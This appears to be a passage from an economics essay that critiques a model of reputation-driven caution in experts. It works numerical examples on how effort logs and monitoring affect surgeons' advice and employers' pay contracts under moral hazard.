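The paper's notation may hide the problem. The proofs write effort as a function of s, the symbol for the expert's private signal, but the paper's numerical benchmark, a worked example, makes clear that s there stands for the cutoff, which the public knows in equilibrium. If implementers instead saw the evidence and worked harder when it was stronger, the public could learn something about it from a log of their effort, and the log would then affect the expert's reputation after successes too. The appendix that is supposed to formalise the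 comparison doesn't help, because its monitor is a signal of the expert's ability, not of anyone's effort.

### An example in which effort varies

The log matters only if effort varies for reasons the public can't see. For example, some patients live far from the clinic, and some teams are short of staff in a given week. Elsewhere in the paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova let the cost of effort vary at random between implementers, but they don't combine this with the log.

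Suppose, then, that effort costs some implementers three times as much as others, and that the public can't tell which kind is at work. If the two costs are about 0.36e² and 1.08e², implementers who think the project good with probability 0.65 choose efforts of 0.9 and 0.3. The two kinds are equally common, and which one turns up has nothing to do with the expert's ability or the quality of the project. The expert can't tell them apart in advance either. Bayes' rule then gives:

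| What the public sees | Probability if the expert is able | Probability if less able | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no log | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.615 |
| Failure, no log | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.426 |
| Failure, when the log shows effort of 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.337 |
| Failure, when the log shows effort of 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.472 |

Reputation after a success is 0.615 with or without a log. About 34 percent of failures follow high effort and 66 percent follow low effort, so the average reputation after a failure is 0.34 × 0.337 + 0.66 × 0.472 = 0.426, the same as without the log. This part of the proof is correct as long as the average uses the public's probabilities.

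Lukyanov and Vlasova explain their result by saying that a record of effort makes failures less revealing about the expert's ability, but this is true only of failures after low effort. Overall, the outcome and the record together are more informative about ability than the outcome alone, since anyone who has both can ignore the record.

### The expert expects a different average

The expert has seen private evidence and thinks the project good with probability μ, which need not be 0.65. For this expert, a project carried out with effort e fails with probability 1 − eμ. If μ = 0.8, the probability of failure is 0.28 after high effort and 0.76 after low effort. A failure is therefore much more likely to have followed low effort, and the expected reputation after a failure is

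(0.28 × 0.337 + 0.76 × 0.472) / (0.28 + 0.76) = 0.436.

If μ = 0.5, the weights are 0.55 and 0.85, and the expected reputation is 0.419. Only an expert who agrees with the public that μ = 0.65 expects 0.426.

A surgeon with strong evidence reasons that if this operation fails, the patient probably skipped the exercises and the log will show it. A surgeon with weak evidence knows that the operation could easily fail even if everyone works hard, and the surgeon could not then blame the patient, because the log would show that the exercises were done.

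The theorem that Kartik and colleagues proved about people with different starting beliefs covers this case exactly, once one applies it to the project instead of the expert. The expert and the public disagree about whether the project is good, but they agree on how likely each outcome and log entry would be if it were good or bad. The expert therefore expects the log to bring the public's belief about the project closer to μ. The expert's reputation rises in a straight line with that belief, from 0.286 if the public is certain that the project was bad to 0.615 if it is certain that the project was good. So an expert who is more confident than the public expects the log to help their reputation, and an expert who is less confident expects it to do harm. The expected reputations after recommending the project, counting successes as well as failures, are:

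| Expert's probability that the project is good | Without a log | With the log | If the public later learned for certain whether the project was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.549 |
| 0.65 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.483 | 0.478 | 0.451 |

Lukyanov and Vlasova's proof applies the average that holds for the public to an expert with private evidence. Their numerical method similarly calculates an able expert's chance of success from the public's belief about the project, although the cutoff is supposed to depend on the expert's own evidence.

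### Why the expert at the cutoff matters

A surgeon who is 95 percent sure that an operation is right will probably recommend it with or without a log, and one who is 10 percent sure will not. The log changes advice only when the surgeon is close to indifferent, so its effect on the cutoff depends on what an expert at the cutoff expects from it. That expert is the least confident of the able experts who recommend the project. The public doesn't see how strong the evidence was, so it judges every recommendation as if it were an average one.

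Kartik and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of voluntary testing. A seller has private evidence about the quality of a product and decides whether to pay for a public test. The seller's payoff is the quality that the market expects after seeing the result, or after seeing that there was no test, minus any cost of testing. Sellers with good enough evidence take the test. The seller who only just decides to take it is in a pool with others who have better evidence, so the market starts out thinking too well of this seller's product, and a more accurate test would correct more of the mistake. As a result, more informative tests attract fewer sellers. (This holds for the highest and lowest equilibrium cutoffs when there are several.)

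The effect can be large. Suppose quality is either 0 or 1, sellers' estimates of the probability that it is 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test costs 0.3. If the test is pure noise, everyone takes it, because buyers would assume the worst of anyone who refused. If it is perfectly accurate, only sellers with estimates above 0.6 take it. A seller at 0.6 who takes the test expects a price of 0.6, which leaves 0.3 after paying for the test. Refusing would also bring 0.3, the average quality of the products whose sellers refuse.

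Recommending a risky project resembles taking a test, since both expose private evidence to a public result. This suggests that better monitoring could make experts more cautious even when V is a straight line. But in the advice model, the public also suspects that the expert may not be able, which lowers its opinion of the project. In the example, able experts who recommend a project are right 80 percent of the time, while the public gives the project only a 65 percent chance of success. An able expert with a cutoff of 70 percent would be more confident than the public even at the cutoff, and would expect the log to help.

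A high reputation removes most of this advantage, although trusted experts are the ones whose caution the log is supposed to reduce. If the expert's reputation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, with the same success rates, the public would give the project a 0.77 probability of being good, and the same expert at a cutoff of 0.7 would expect the log to hurt. An able expert's cutoff has to be below 0.8, the average for all the projects that able experts recommend, so a trusted expert at the cutoff can be at most slightly more confident than the public.

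### What the shape of V does to the cutoff

The expert's attitude to risk comes on top of these expectations. To see how the two combine, suppose that the expert cares only about reputation and that safe advice leaves it at 0.5. With the log, recommending the project is worth

½ × [0.9μ × V(0.615) + (1 − 0.9μ) × V(0.337)] + ½ × [0.3μ × V(0.615) + (1 − 0.3μ) × V(0.472)].

If V = x², where x is the expert's reputation, this comes to 0.1683 + 0.1426μ. Without the log it is 0.1817 + 0.1182μ. Safe advice is worth 0.25, so the expert breaks even at μ = 0.578 without the log and 0.573 with it. The log makes this expert very slightly bolder. If V is the square root of x, which is concave, the log makes the expert very slightly more cautious:

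| V | Cutoff without a log | Cutoff with the log | Belief at which the log makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| x (straight line) | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Square root of x (concave) | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.693 |

These effects are tiny. If an able expert's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the log would change the advice in about five cases per thousand when V = x² and in about two per thousand when V is the square root. A log that identifies the effort level correctly only four times in five moves the cutoff about a third as far. Even if implementers put in either full effort or none, a perfect log would move the cutoffs only from 0.579 to 0.567 and from 0.687 to 0.690.

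The effects are small because the shape of V and the difference in confidence between the expert and the public partly offset each other. An expert with V = x² likes risk, and so recommends projects that the public would consider a worse bet. At the cutoff, this expert is less confident than the public and expects the log to lower the average reputation after a failure from 0.426 to 0.423. That loss cancels almost three-quarters of the gain from the convex V. The expert with the square-root V demands stronger evidence, is more confident than the public at the cutoff, and expects the log to raise the average to 0.428, which offsets more than four-fifths of the Jensen loss.

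If these experts used the public's odds after a failure, as the proof assumes, the cutoffs would move to 0.555 and 0.701. This assumption therefore overstates the effect by a factor of more than four in the first case and more than eight in the second.

All these figures hold the public's reading of a recommendation fixed. If the cutoff fell, experts would recommend some weaker projects, and p_H and p_L would change. The figures also hold V fixed, although a better log would affect the value of an expert's future cases. Some of the shifts are as small as half a percentage point, so either omission could matter.

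### How easily the sign changes

The last column of the table shows when the log makes an expert bolder. With V = x², the log makes recommending more attractive to an expert whose belief is above 0.548 and less attractive to one with a lower belief. The cutoff starts at 0.578, slightly above that point, so the log lowers it. In general, the cutoff moves part of the way towards the belief at which the log makes no difference. It closes 17 percent of the gap if V = x² and 26 percent if V = √x.

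So anything that moves the cutoff across that point also reverses the effect of the log. Suppose safe advice lowers the expert's reputation slightly, to 0.49, because able experts find more projects worth recommending. With V = x², the log then raises the cutoff from 0.494 to 0.503. If safe advice raises reputation to 0.51 and V is the square root, the log lowers the cutoff from 0.776 to 0.755, so the expert becomes bolder.

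Fees have the same kind of effect. Lukyanov and Vlasova's model includes an immediate benefit φ from recommending the risky option, which they set to zero in their numerical benchmark. Suppose V = x², safe advice leaves reputation at 0.5 again, and each recommendation earns the expert a fee worth 0.02 in units of V. The fee lowers the cutoff to 0.409 without a log, and the log raises it to 0.433. If each recommendation instead burdens the expert by 0.02, perhaps through paperwork and complaints, the log lowers the cutoff from 0.747 to 0.713. So the log makes a surgeon who is paid per operation more cautious and one who finds operations a burden less cautious, even though both have the same convex V.

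Changing V alone can also reverse the sign, even if V stays convex. Suppose V is a straight line up to a reputation of 0.5 and 25 percent steeper above that. All the reputations that can follow a failure lie on the lower part of the line, so the expert gains nothing from spreading them out. But the larger reward for success makes the expert willing to recommend projects on weaker evidence than the public assumes, and such an expert expects the log to do harm. The log therefore raises the cutoff from 0.564 to 0.581. If the line is instead 20 percent flatter above 0.5, V is concave, but the log lowers the cutoff from 0.740 to 0.718.

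The convex example with the steeper line meets the conditions the proof relies on, including variation in effort that the public can't see, but the proof's conclusion still fails there. Because the expert's odds differ from the public's, convexity isn't enough to guarantee the result.

### Whether V is convex in the model

The monitoring proof cites the paper's assumption A3 for the claim that V is convex. But A3 requires only that u, the expert's benefit from reputation in each period, increases with reputation, and an increasing function can be concave, like the square root. If the expert cares very little about the future, V is almost exactly u plus whatever they earn from recommending, so V can't be convex for every u that A3 allows.

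Lukyanov and Vlasova offer a separate proof that V is convex. It starts from an equation in which the expert's value consists of the benefit φ from recommending and the value of future reputation. The equation leaves out u, which is the reason the expert cares about reputation. If φ is zero, as in the numerical benchmark, the equation's only bounded solution is V = 0 at every reputation. In the benchmark, they choose a convex u, u = π².

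They also seem to have had a concave V in mind for part of the paper. When they outline the proof that cutoffs rise with reputation, they describe convexity as diminishing returns, which is what concavity means. They use the same phrase in their proof that more patient experts are more cautious. In another version of that proof, they use Jensen's inequality to show that an expert with a convex V gains from a gamble that is fair at the public's odds. They then argue that this gain becomes negative when the expert's reputation is high enough, but the inequality rules that out.

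The shape of V affects how the paper's two main results fit together. The result on caution requires established experts to fear a fall in reputation more than they value a rise, which is natural if V is concave. The result on monitoring requires them to prefer their reputation to be more spread out. V could have both properties at different levels of reputation, but the shape assumed for one result doesn't justify the shape needed for the other. In a later revision, Lukyanov and Vlasova make the expert's income from reputation concave instead.

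### What survives

A result like the original still holds if we add a condition on the expert's confidence. Suppose that effort varies in ways neither the public nor the expert can foresee, that this variation is independent of the expert's ability and the project, and that the log doesn't change how hard people work. Suppose also that V is fixed and that the public interprets a recommendation the same way with or without the log. If V is convex and the expert at the cutoff is at least as confident in the project as the public is, then a more informative log cannot raise the cutoff.

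First, at the public's odds, the log spreads out the reputations that can follow a failure without changing their average, so an expert with a convex V does not lose on average. Second, an expert who is more confident than the public thinks a failure is more likely to have followed low effort, and such failures harm reputation less. This expert therefore expects to do at least as well from the log as they would at the public's odds. The same reasoning in reverse shows that if V is concave and the expert at the cutoff is no more confident than the public, a more informative log cannot lower the cutoff.

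In the remaining cases, the expert's beliefs and attitude to risk have opposite effects, and only a calculation can show which is larger. These cases include every expert with a curved V who cares only about reputation and whose reputation stays the same after safe advice, which is a problem for the original claim. If V is convex, such an expert is willing to take a gamble that is fair at the public's odds, so the cutoff can't be above the public's belief. If V is concave, the cutoff can't be below that belief. The conditions for a definite answer are more likely to hold when something besides the reputational gamble moves the cutoff the other way, such as the burden of paperwork in the example with V = x².

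The case for the log is better if the surgeon can predict how hard the patient will work. Suppose V is a straight line, safe advice leaves reputation at 0.5, and the surgeon knows before giving advice whether effort will be 0.9 or 0.3. Without a log, the public can't distinguish the two kinds of patient, so a failure with either does the same damage to the surgeon's reputation. The surgeon therefore prefers to operate on the hard-working ones. Once the public realises this, it assumes that any patient who had the operation worked hard, and a failure lowers the surgeon's reputation to 0.337. The operation then needs a 58.5 percent chance of success to match the expected reputation from safe advice. A patient whose effort is 0.3 has at most a 30 percent chance, so the surgeon never recommends the operation to such a patient, however good the scans look.

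With an accurate public log, a failure with this patient lowers the surgeon's reputation only to 0.472, and a 19.5 percent chance of success is enough for the surgeon to recommend the operation. The surgeon now recommends it to either kind of patient whenever the probability that it is the right treatment is at least 0.65. This was already the cutoff for hard-working patients without the log, if p_H and p_L stay the same. The log makes the surgeon bolder here even if V is not convex, because the public no longer blames the surgeon for a lack of effort that the surgeon could foresee. Whether the patients gain depends on whether an operation with at most a 30 percent chance of success is worth having.

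## The revised model: when risk aversion makes experts cautious

In 2026 Lukyanov and Vlasova rewrote their paper under the title *Endogenous Vindication*. The 2025 proof wrongly applied the public's average to the expert. In the new model the expert and the public agree about the odds whenever the expert recommends a project, so the average is the same for both. The payoff from reputation is also concave. The rewrite drops the 2025 proposition on better effort records and has no other result about effort monitors. But it does give the loss from exposing a reputation to a more informative test, and we can use that to work out what a log of effort would do.

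The expert's ability is fixed, and neither the expert nor the public knows whether it is high or low. A new client arrives each period, and the risky project suits the client's case half the time. The expert privately reaches a favourable or unfavourable assessment, which is right with probability q_H if the expert's ability is high and q_L if it is low. Experts of both types reach favourable assessments equally often, so they learn nothing about their own ability from an assessment alone.

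A surgeon can recommend an operation only by presenting a favourable assessment, such as a documented finding that the patient is eligible. The surgeon may withhold a favourable assessment and advise conservative care, but can't invent one. Once the surgeon recommends the operation, everyone has the same evidence and believes the operation suits the patient with probability p = πq_H + (1 − π)q_L.

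The client also implements the project. As before, a suitable project succeeds with probability equal to the client's effort e, and an unsuitable one always fails. Going ahead has a fixed cost on top of the cost of effort, so clients may ignore an expert with a low reputation. If the client doesn't go ahead, there is no outcome and the expert's reputation doesn't change. As in the 2025 model, clients work harder for an expert they trust and the public can infer how hard, so nobody would learn anything new from an effort log unless effort varied for some other reason.

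### Three terms in the decision

The expert puts weight α on the client's surplus, which is the value of a success (set at 1) minus the client's costs. The expert also receives βr(π) in every period, where r is the payoff from reputation, and discounts next period's payoffs by a factor of δ. Lukyanov and Vlasova explain that r can be concave if employers pay a wage that rises linearly with reputation and the expert is averse to income risk.

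Suppose the expert has a favourable assessment. Withholding it leaves reputation at π and is worth δV(π). Releasing it is worth αg(π) + δE[V(π′)], where g is the client's expected surplus and π′ is the reputation after the outcome. To compare the two, split V(π) into two parts. The first, βr(π)/(1 − δ), is what the expert would receive if reputation never moved again. The second, u(π), is the value of being able to give advice in future. Then

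gain from releasing = αg(π) − [δβ/(1 − δ)] × J(π) + δ × (E[u(π′)] − u(π)),

where J(π) = r(π) − E[r(π′)] is the Jensen loss.

The client's surplus favours releasing the advice, and the Jensen loss counts against it. The factor multiplying this loss can be large because a change in reputation affects the expert's payoff in every later period. The last term is the change in the value of future opportunities. A success leads later clients to work harder, while a failure may leave the expert with a reputation at which nobody follows their advice.

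If r is linear or convex, the expert never gains by withholding advice that a client would follow. Suppose withholding were strictly better at some reputation. The expert's reputation would then stay the same, so the expert would withhold again at the next favourable assessment and never give advice, making u(π) zero. But then none of the three terms could be negative, because the client expects a surplus of at least zero, a linear or convex r involves no Jensen loss, and the option of giving advice later is worth at least zero. Giving the advice would therefore be at least as good as withholding it, which contradicts the assumption. This holds however much the expert cares about reputation.

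The shape of r depends partly on how employers pay. In *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986) showed that when managers' talent becomes known over time, career concerns alone can make them and their superiors disagree about risk. The best wage contract in their model is an option on the value of the manager's talent, so the manager gains if that value turns out high and has some protection if it turns out low. This protection makes the manager want to invest too much, and the firm often has to ration capital in response.

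### Why the certificate matters

Experts who don't know their own ability can be cautious for reasons other than risk aversion. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara, 2019) assumes the same shared uncertainty and a payoff that rises linearly with the public's probability that the expert is good. But the expert can send any message, whatever the evidence, and the audience gets better feedback if the message makes it think that the project is probably good.

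Suppose only 30 percent of projects are good. Able experts assess projects correctly 90 percent of the time, less able experts do so 60 percent of the time, and the two types are equally common. An expert with a favourable assessment then thinks the project is good with probability 0.56. Because most projects are bad, less able experts reach favourable assessments more often than able ones do, so a favourable assessment makes it more likely that the expert is less able. If the expert reports it honestly and the truth comes out, the expert's reputation will average 0.425. If the expert advises against the project instead, nobody tries it, and an audience that expects honesty raises the expert's reputation to 0.55. Experts therefore can't be expected to report honestly.

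Camara finds that a high reputation can make this problem worse. Audiences are swayed more by a trusted expert, so a negative report from one suppresses more of the feedback that might expose it. A less trusted expert may be able to give credible advice where a more trusted one can't.

Lukyanov and Vlasova rule out this source of caution by assumption. In their model, half of all cases suit the project, so neither assessment is a bad sign about ability, and an expert who keeps quiet gets no credit for it. Their result that only a concave payoff leads to withholding therefore applies to experts who must document their reasons, but may not apply to a critic or investment adviser who can say anything.

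### What more effort reveals about the expert

When clients work harder, the outcome becomes more informative about the expert's ability. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove this with a garbling. Suppose q_H = 0.9, q_L = 0.6 and clients make an effort of 0.8. An able expert's recommended projects then succeed 72 percent of the time and a less able expert's 48 percent. Suppose also that a clerk tosses a fair coin after each success and records a failure if it lands heads. The recorded success rates are 36 and 24 percent, the same as at an effort of 0.4. The coin toss doesn't depend on ability, so the outcome at effort 0.4 is a garbling of the outcome at 0.8. The same argument works for any two efforts if the clerk keeps each success with probability equal to the lower effort divided by the higher one.

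No clerk can reverse this, because turning 36 and 24 percent back into 72 and 48 would require counting every success twice, and no way of relabelling successes and failures does that.

As before, the additional information comes from failures. At a reputation of 0.5, a failure lowers reputation to 0.457 if effort was 0.4 and to 0.35 if effort was 0.8, while a success raises it to 0.6 at either effort level.

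The Jensen loss has a simple formula if r is quadratic. Suppose r is a straight line minus π², which gives it what might be called unit curvature. The Jensen loss is then the variance of the next reputation. For a gamble with two outcomes and no average change, the variance is the possible rise multiplied by the possible fall. Writing d for q_H − q_L,

J = [dπ(1 − π)/p] × [dπ(1 − π)e/(1 − ep)] = d²π²(1 − π)²e / [p(1 − ep)].

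At a reputation of 0.5, p is 0.75 and the possible rise is 0.10. If effort is 0.4, the possible fall is 0.043 and the loss is 0.10 × 0.043 = 0.0043. If effort doubles to 0.8, the possible fall is 0.15 and the loss is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, about three and a half times as large.

### Adding an effort log

Applying this formula to a log, which Lukyanov and Vlasova don't do, takes only a small change to the model. Suppose clients make an effort of 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the expert or the project, and nobody else can tell which. Without a log, the outcome is as informative as if effort were always 0.6, because the chance of success rises linearly with effort, and the Jensen loss is 0.0082. An accurate public log shows which effort the client made, so the loss is 0.0043 half the time and 0.015 the other half, an average of 0.0096. The log therefore increases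 the loss by about 18 percent.

In the earlier example with two effort levels, a cautious expert was more confident in the project than the public was, and that offset most of the Jensen loss. Here the public has already learned everything the expert knows about the project from the recommendation, so nothing offsets the loss.

Whether the log changes the advice depends on the other terms. Suppose that δβ/(1 − δ) is 20 times α, as when δ = 0.8 and β is five times α. Suppose also that the fixed cost of going ahead is 0.05, which is low enough for clients to follow advice from anyone, and that the expert has only one favourable case left but will keep benefiting from reputation. The third term is then zero, and the expert compares the client's surplus with 20 times the Jensen loss. If effort costs half the clients 0.94e² and the other half 0.47e², they choose efforts of 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.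 These are the first two cases in the table, and the others vary effort and its cost.

| Case | Client's surplus | 20 × Jensen loss | Best choice for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of 0.4 or 0.8, no log | 0.175 | 0.164 | Recommend |
| Effort of 0.4 or 0.8, accurate log | 0.175 | 0.193 | Withhold |
| Effort costly for everyone, effort 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.086 | Recommend |
| Effort cheap for everyone, effort 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.300 | Withhold |
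| Effort costly, but a log pushes effort from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.120 | Withhold |

In the first two cases the log changes nothing about the operation or the patient's effort, yet the patient no longer gets the operation. I chose the figures to make the margin narrow. With a career weight of 15 instead of 20, the surgeon would recommend the operation with or without the log.

An expert with more cases to come might be less cautious. The value of future opportunities is zero at reputations where the expert would withhold advice and positive where the expert would give it. Spreading out reputation can therefore raise the average of this value, much as volatility raises the value of an option. The log can then increase both the second term and the third, and finding out which effect is larger requires a full calculation.

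### Logs that make people work harder

So far the log has not affected clients' effort. If it also makes clients work harder, each failure becomes stronger evidence against the expert. But the client's surplus changes too, and whether it rises or falls depends on why clients work harder.

A log could make effort easier, for instance by reminding patients when to exercise. The third and fourth cases in the table show that when effort becomes easier for everyone, the client's surplus can rise from 0.10 to 0.25 while the loss to the expert's reputation rises from 0.086 to 0.30. The expert then stops recommending the project, even though it has become more valuable to the client.

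Cheaper effort can even end advice altogether. Suppose the expert in the table's example expects a new client in every period. The career weight is still 20, but δ is only 0.2, so the expert cares much less about the next period than about this one. With cheap effort, the possibility of giving advice later adds less than 0.048 to the gain from releasing, too little to make up the shortfall of 0.05. The expert withholds and, because reputation stays at 0.5, does the same with every later client. With costly effort, the expert recommends the project.

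This example shows only that the outcome is possible. It requires a career weight high enough for a small change in reputation to outweigh a large benefit to the client. With a career weight of 10, the expert in the table would recommend the project whether effort was easy or hard.

A log may instead raise effort by putting pressure on people, without changing the cost of effort. In the last case in the table, clients who would have chosen an effort of 0.4 choose 0.5 because someone is keeping a record. They were already balancing the cost of effort against the chance of success, so the extra effort slightly lowers their surplus, while the cost to the expert's reputation rises by 40 percent. Both changes make the expert more cautious. The surplus could rise instead if the people doing the work had been neglecting benefits to others, as a ward team might if patients bear most of the consequences.

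These results also depend on hard work making failures easier to interpret. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, describe the opposite case. An adviser warns that a task will be difficult, and workers choose between a standard procedure, which fails exactly when the warning is right, and an intensive one, which always succeeds. Success with the intensive procedure does not show whether the warning was justified, so the public then learns about the adviser only from an occasional separate assessment.

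Suppose a high-ability adviser's warnings are right 90 percent of the time, a low-ability adviser's are right 60 percent of the time, and the adviser's reputation is 0.5. With unit curvature, the Jensen loss is 0.03 under the standard procedure. If one task in ten gets an equally informative assessment under the intensive procedure, the loss there is 0.003. A log that pushed workers towards the intensive procedure would therefore make such an adviser bolder.

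In Lashkery and Lukyanov's equilibrium, the adviser even withholds a project after a good result so that the next worker doesn't learn the standard procedure from a predecessor. That worker then finds the intensive procedure easier and uses it on the adviser's next project, which protects the adviser's improved reputation.

### Silence, and what outside reports can repair

The revised model also changes which experts are cautious. In the 2025 model, reputational conservatism meant that the best-regarded experts demanded the strongest evidence. In the new model, an expert releases favourable advice only if their reputation is above a certain level, because a well-regarded expert's clients gain more from the project and a single outcome can hardly change a reputation already close to 1.

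This pattern requires the Jensen loss to fall as reputation rises, wherever clients are willing to act. A concave payoff doesn't guarantee that. When Lukyanov and Vlasova concentrated the curvature of r around a reputation of 0.92, the expert in their numerical solution gave advice below 0.85, withheld it between 0.85 and 0.91, and gave it again above 0.91. They present this as an illustration because the numerical error was too large for a proof.

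In the main example, q_H and q_L are again 0.9 and 0.6, effort costs e²/2, and δ is 0.8. Clients act on advice from any expert with a reputation of at least 0.667. Experts who care little about reputation (β/α = 0.1) give advice once their reputation reaches that level, but the threshold rises to 0.737 if β/α is 1 and to 0.870 if it is 5.

An expert whose reputation falls below the threshold never gives favourable advice again, because without projects there are no outcomes to restore that reputation. Less able experts always fall below the threshold eventually, and some able experts do too after a run of bad luck. An able expert who starts with a reputation of 0.90 has a 16, 22 or 53 percent chance of falling below it, depending on which of the three thresholds applies.

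When the threshold is higher, the tests that still take place are more informative, because the experts are more trusted and the clients work harder. But the public learns less overall. Anyone who has the record from the lower threshold can reproduce the record from the higher one by discarding everything after reputation first falls below the higher threshold, so the record from the lower threshold is at least as informative in Blackwell's order.

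Outside reports on the expert's routine work could end the silence, although Lukyanov and Vlasova don't model other forms of monitoring. Adding such reports to their main example would restore learning about ability, but would not recover the surplus that clients lose through delay. Suppose a reviewer checks one of a surgeon's routine diagnoses every ten periods, and an able surgeon gets these right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a less able one. Without the reviews, a surgeon with a reputation of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.870 would stay below the threshold. One correct diagnosis raises the surgeon's reputation to 0.895, so the surgeon starts recommending operations again, if the reviews don't change the threshold. One wrong diagnosis lowers it to 0.586, and the surgeon then needs four correct ones in a row to rise above the threshold.

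The public will eventually recognise an able surgeon if the reviews continue, but in the ten periods before the first review, the surgeon withholds five favourable assessments on average. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's example, each would have given a patient an expected surplus of about 0.046, so the total loss is 0.23, nearly a quarter of the value of a successful operation. More frequent reviews would shorten the wait, but a good review can't help patients who have already gone without surgery.

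## Theory of pay: what a better monitor is worth to an employer

A hospital can also use a log of effort to decide what to pay the people who carry out treatment. Suppose nobody's reputation is at stake, and the hospital only wants a physiotherapist to work hard at the lowest cost. Economists call this a *moral-hazard* problem. The hospital can't see how hard the physiotherapist tries, so it can tie pay only to things that effort makes more or less likely, such as a patient's recovery or the entries in a log. In this setting, a more informative log rarely harms the hospital.

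### The cheapest bonus

Suppose high effort costs the worker c more than low effort, and the worker cares only about average pay minus that cost. The hospital can pay a bonus but can't impose a fine, and the worker has no other job to go to. If the log reads "compliant" with probability p_h after high effort and p_l after low effort, a bonus w for a "compliant" entry makes high effort worthwhile when

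p_h w − c ≥ p_l w, or w ≥ c / (p_h − p_l).

The hospital pays the bonus with probability p_h, so the smallest one that works costs p_h c / (p_h − p_l) on average. Paying anything for "non-compliant" would only reward low effort. For log A, its noisy copy B and the inspector's log C, this gives:

| Log | p_h | p_l | Smallest bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.43c | 1.29c |
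| B | 0.74 | 0.32 | 2.38c | 1.76c |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00c | 2.00c |

A ranks above C in this problem, although not in Blackwell's order. Expected pay can also be written as c / (1 − p_l/p_h), so it depends only on how strongly a "compliant" entry points to high effort. Only log C can prove low effort, but that proof is useless to an employer who can't punish low effort. *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* gives a related result for jobs with two possible outcomes. When the limit on fines binds, the comparison uses the likelihood ratio of the high outcome only, along with how much effort raises the chance of that outcome.

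If the hospital could impose fines, all three logs would cost exactly c. With log C, for example, it could pay c for "compliant" and charge c for "non-compliant". A hard-working physiotherapist would always receive c, and one who made little effort would average zero. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk, because pay based on the outcome alone already solves the problem. Monitoring is worth paying for only if fines are limited, as they are here, or the worker dislikes risk.

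### When a signal is worth using

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a worker who dislikes risk. The worker's utility is U(pay) − V(effort), where U is concave, and the employer at first sees only an outcome x, such as how well the patient recovers. If the employer is indifferent to risk, the best pay rule s(x) satisfies

1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a) / f(x, a),

apart from any upper and lower limits on pay. Here f(x, a) is the probability of outcome x when effort is a, and f_a is the rate at which that probability changes as effort rises. The constant λ reflects what it takes to get the worker to accept the job, and μ reflects how hard it is to motivate effort. If μ were zero, pay would be flat and the worker would bear no risk. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so the worker earns more than the flat amount after outcomes that effort makes more likely and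 less after the others.

Now add a log with entry y. The ratio becomes f_a(x, y, a) / f(x, y, a), and pay should depend on y unless the ratio is the same for every y. That happens exactly when

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

In that case, anyone who knows the outcome could simulate the log by adding noise unrelated to effort, so the outcome and the log together are a garbling of the outcome alone. Holmstrom's *informativeness principle* is that a free signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about effort in this sense.

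The proof covers two cases. If a log adds no information about effort, basing pay on it exposes the worker to pointless risk, and the employer can save money by paying a fixed amount for each outcome that gives the worker the same average utility. If the log does add information, the employer can take a given outcome and raise pay slightly after entries that suggest more effort and lower it after the others, without changing the average. Halving this adjustment halves the incentive but cuts the cost of the risk to about a quarter, so a small enough adjustment is always worthwhile. Even casual supervision can therefore benefit both employer and worker if it costs nothing.

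In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's expected life, but a part outside the repairman's control may also fail. If the employer can tell which part failed, the best contract treats a failure of the outside part as though the machine had run for one more expected lifetime. If the expected life is 12 months and the outside part fails after 5, the repairman earns as much as if a part in their care had failed after 17. A surgeon might hope for a similar allowance when a log shows that a patient skipped the exercises, but here a contract sets the size of the allowance in advance.

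An employer can use the principle to tell when a log is better than no log, but not how much the log is worth or which of two logs is better. Holmstrom thought a general comparison would have to use Blackwell's order.

### Why a garbled log costs more

Suppose a worker values £w at √w units and could earn £25 elsewhere for little effort, which is worth 5 units. High effort lowers the worker's well-being by 5 units. If the hospital could see effort, it would pay £100 for high effort, because that leaves the worker with 10 − 5 = 5 units, the same as the other job.

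With log B, the cheapest contract pays £171.48 for "compliant" and £1.42 for "non-compliant", or £127.27 on average. A hospital with log A could copy this contract. After each entry in A, the payroll office would draw a B entry at random, using the clerk's error rate of one in five, and pay what B's contract specifies. At each level of effort, the worker would face the same odds as under log B, and so would still work hard. But the draw adds risk that has nothing to do with effort. After a "compliant" entry in A, it gives the worker an 80 percent chance of £171.48 and a 20 percent chance of £1.42. That costs the hospital £137.47 on average, but the worker would be just as happy with £114.80 for certain, so the hospital can pay that instead. After "non-compliant", it can replace a draw that costs £35.43 on average with a certain £12.76. These fixed payments reduce average pay to £104.59.

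The same argument works for any garbling. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that finding the cheapest way to induce a given action is a convex programming problem when utility is separable, as it is here. Xia credits them with the result that, in such problems, inducing an action never costs more with a Blackwell-better monitor.

Separability matters because effort might change how a worker feels about risk. Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, studied the choice of monitor and pay rule together in a more general model, and gave an example in which random pay makes both sides better off. If people who slack dislike gambles more than people who work hard, a gamble can deter slacking. Pay could then cost the employer less with a noisy log than with an accurate one. But an employer with the accurate log could add the noise to pay directly,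 so this exception matters only if random pay is impossible.

Log C costs the hospital least with this worker. The hospital can pay £100 for "compliant" and nothing for "non-compliant", so a hard-working physiotherapist bears no risk and the cost is the same £100 as if the hospital could see effort. With the worker in the first example, C costs more than A. The garbled log B costs more than A with both workers.

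### Ranking more monitors

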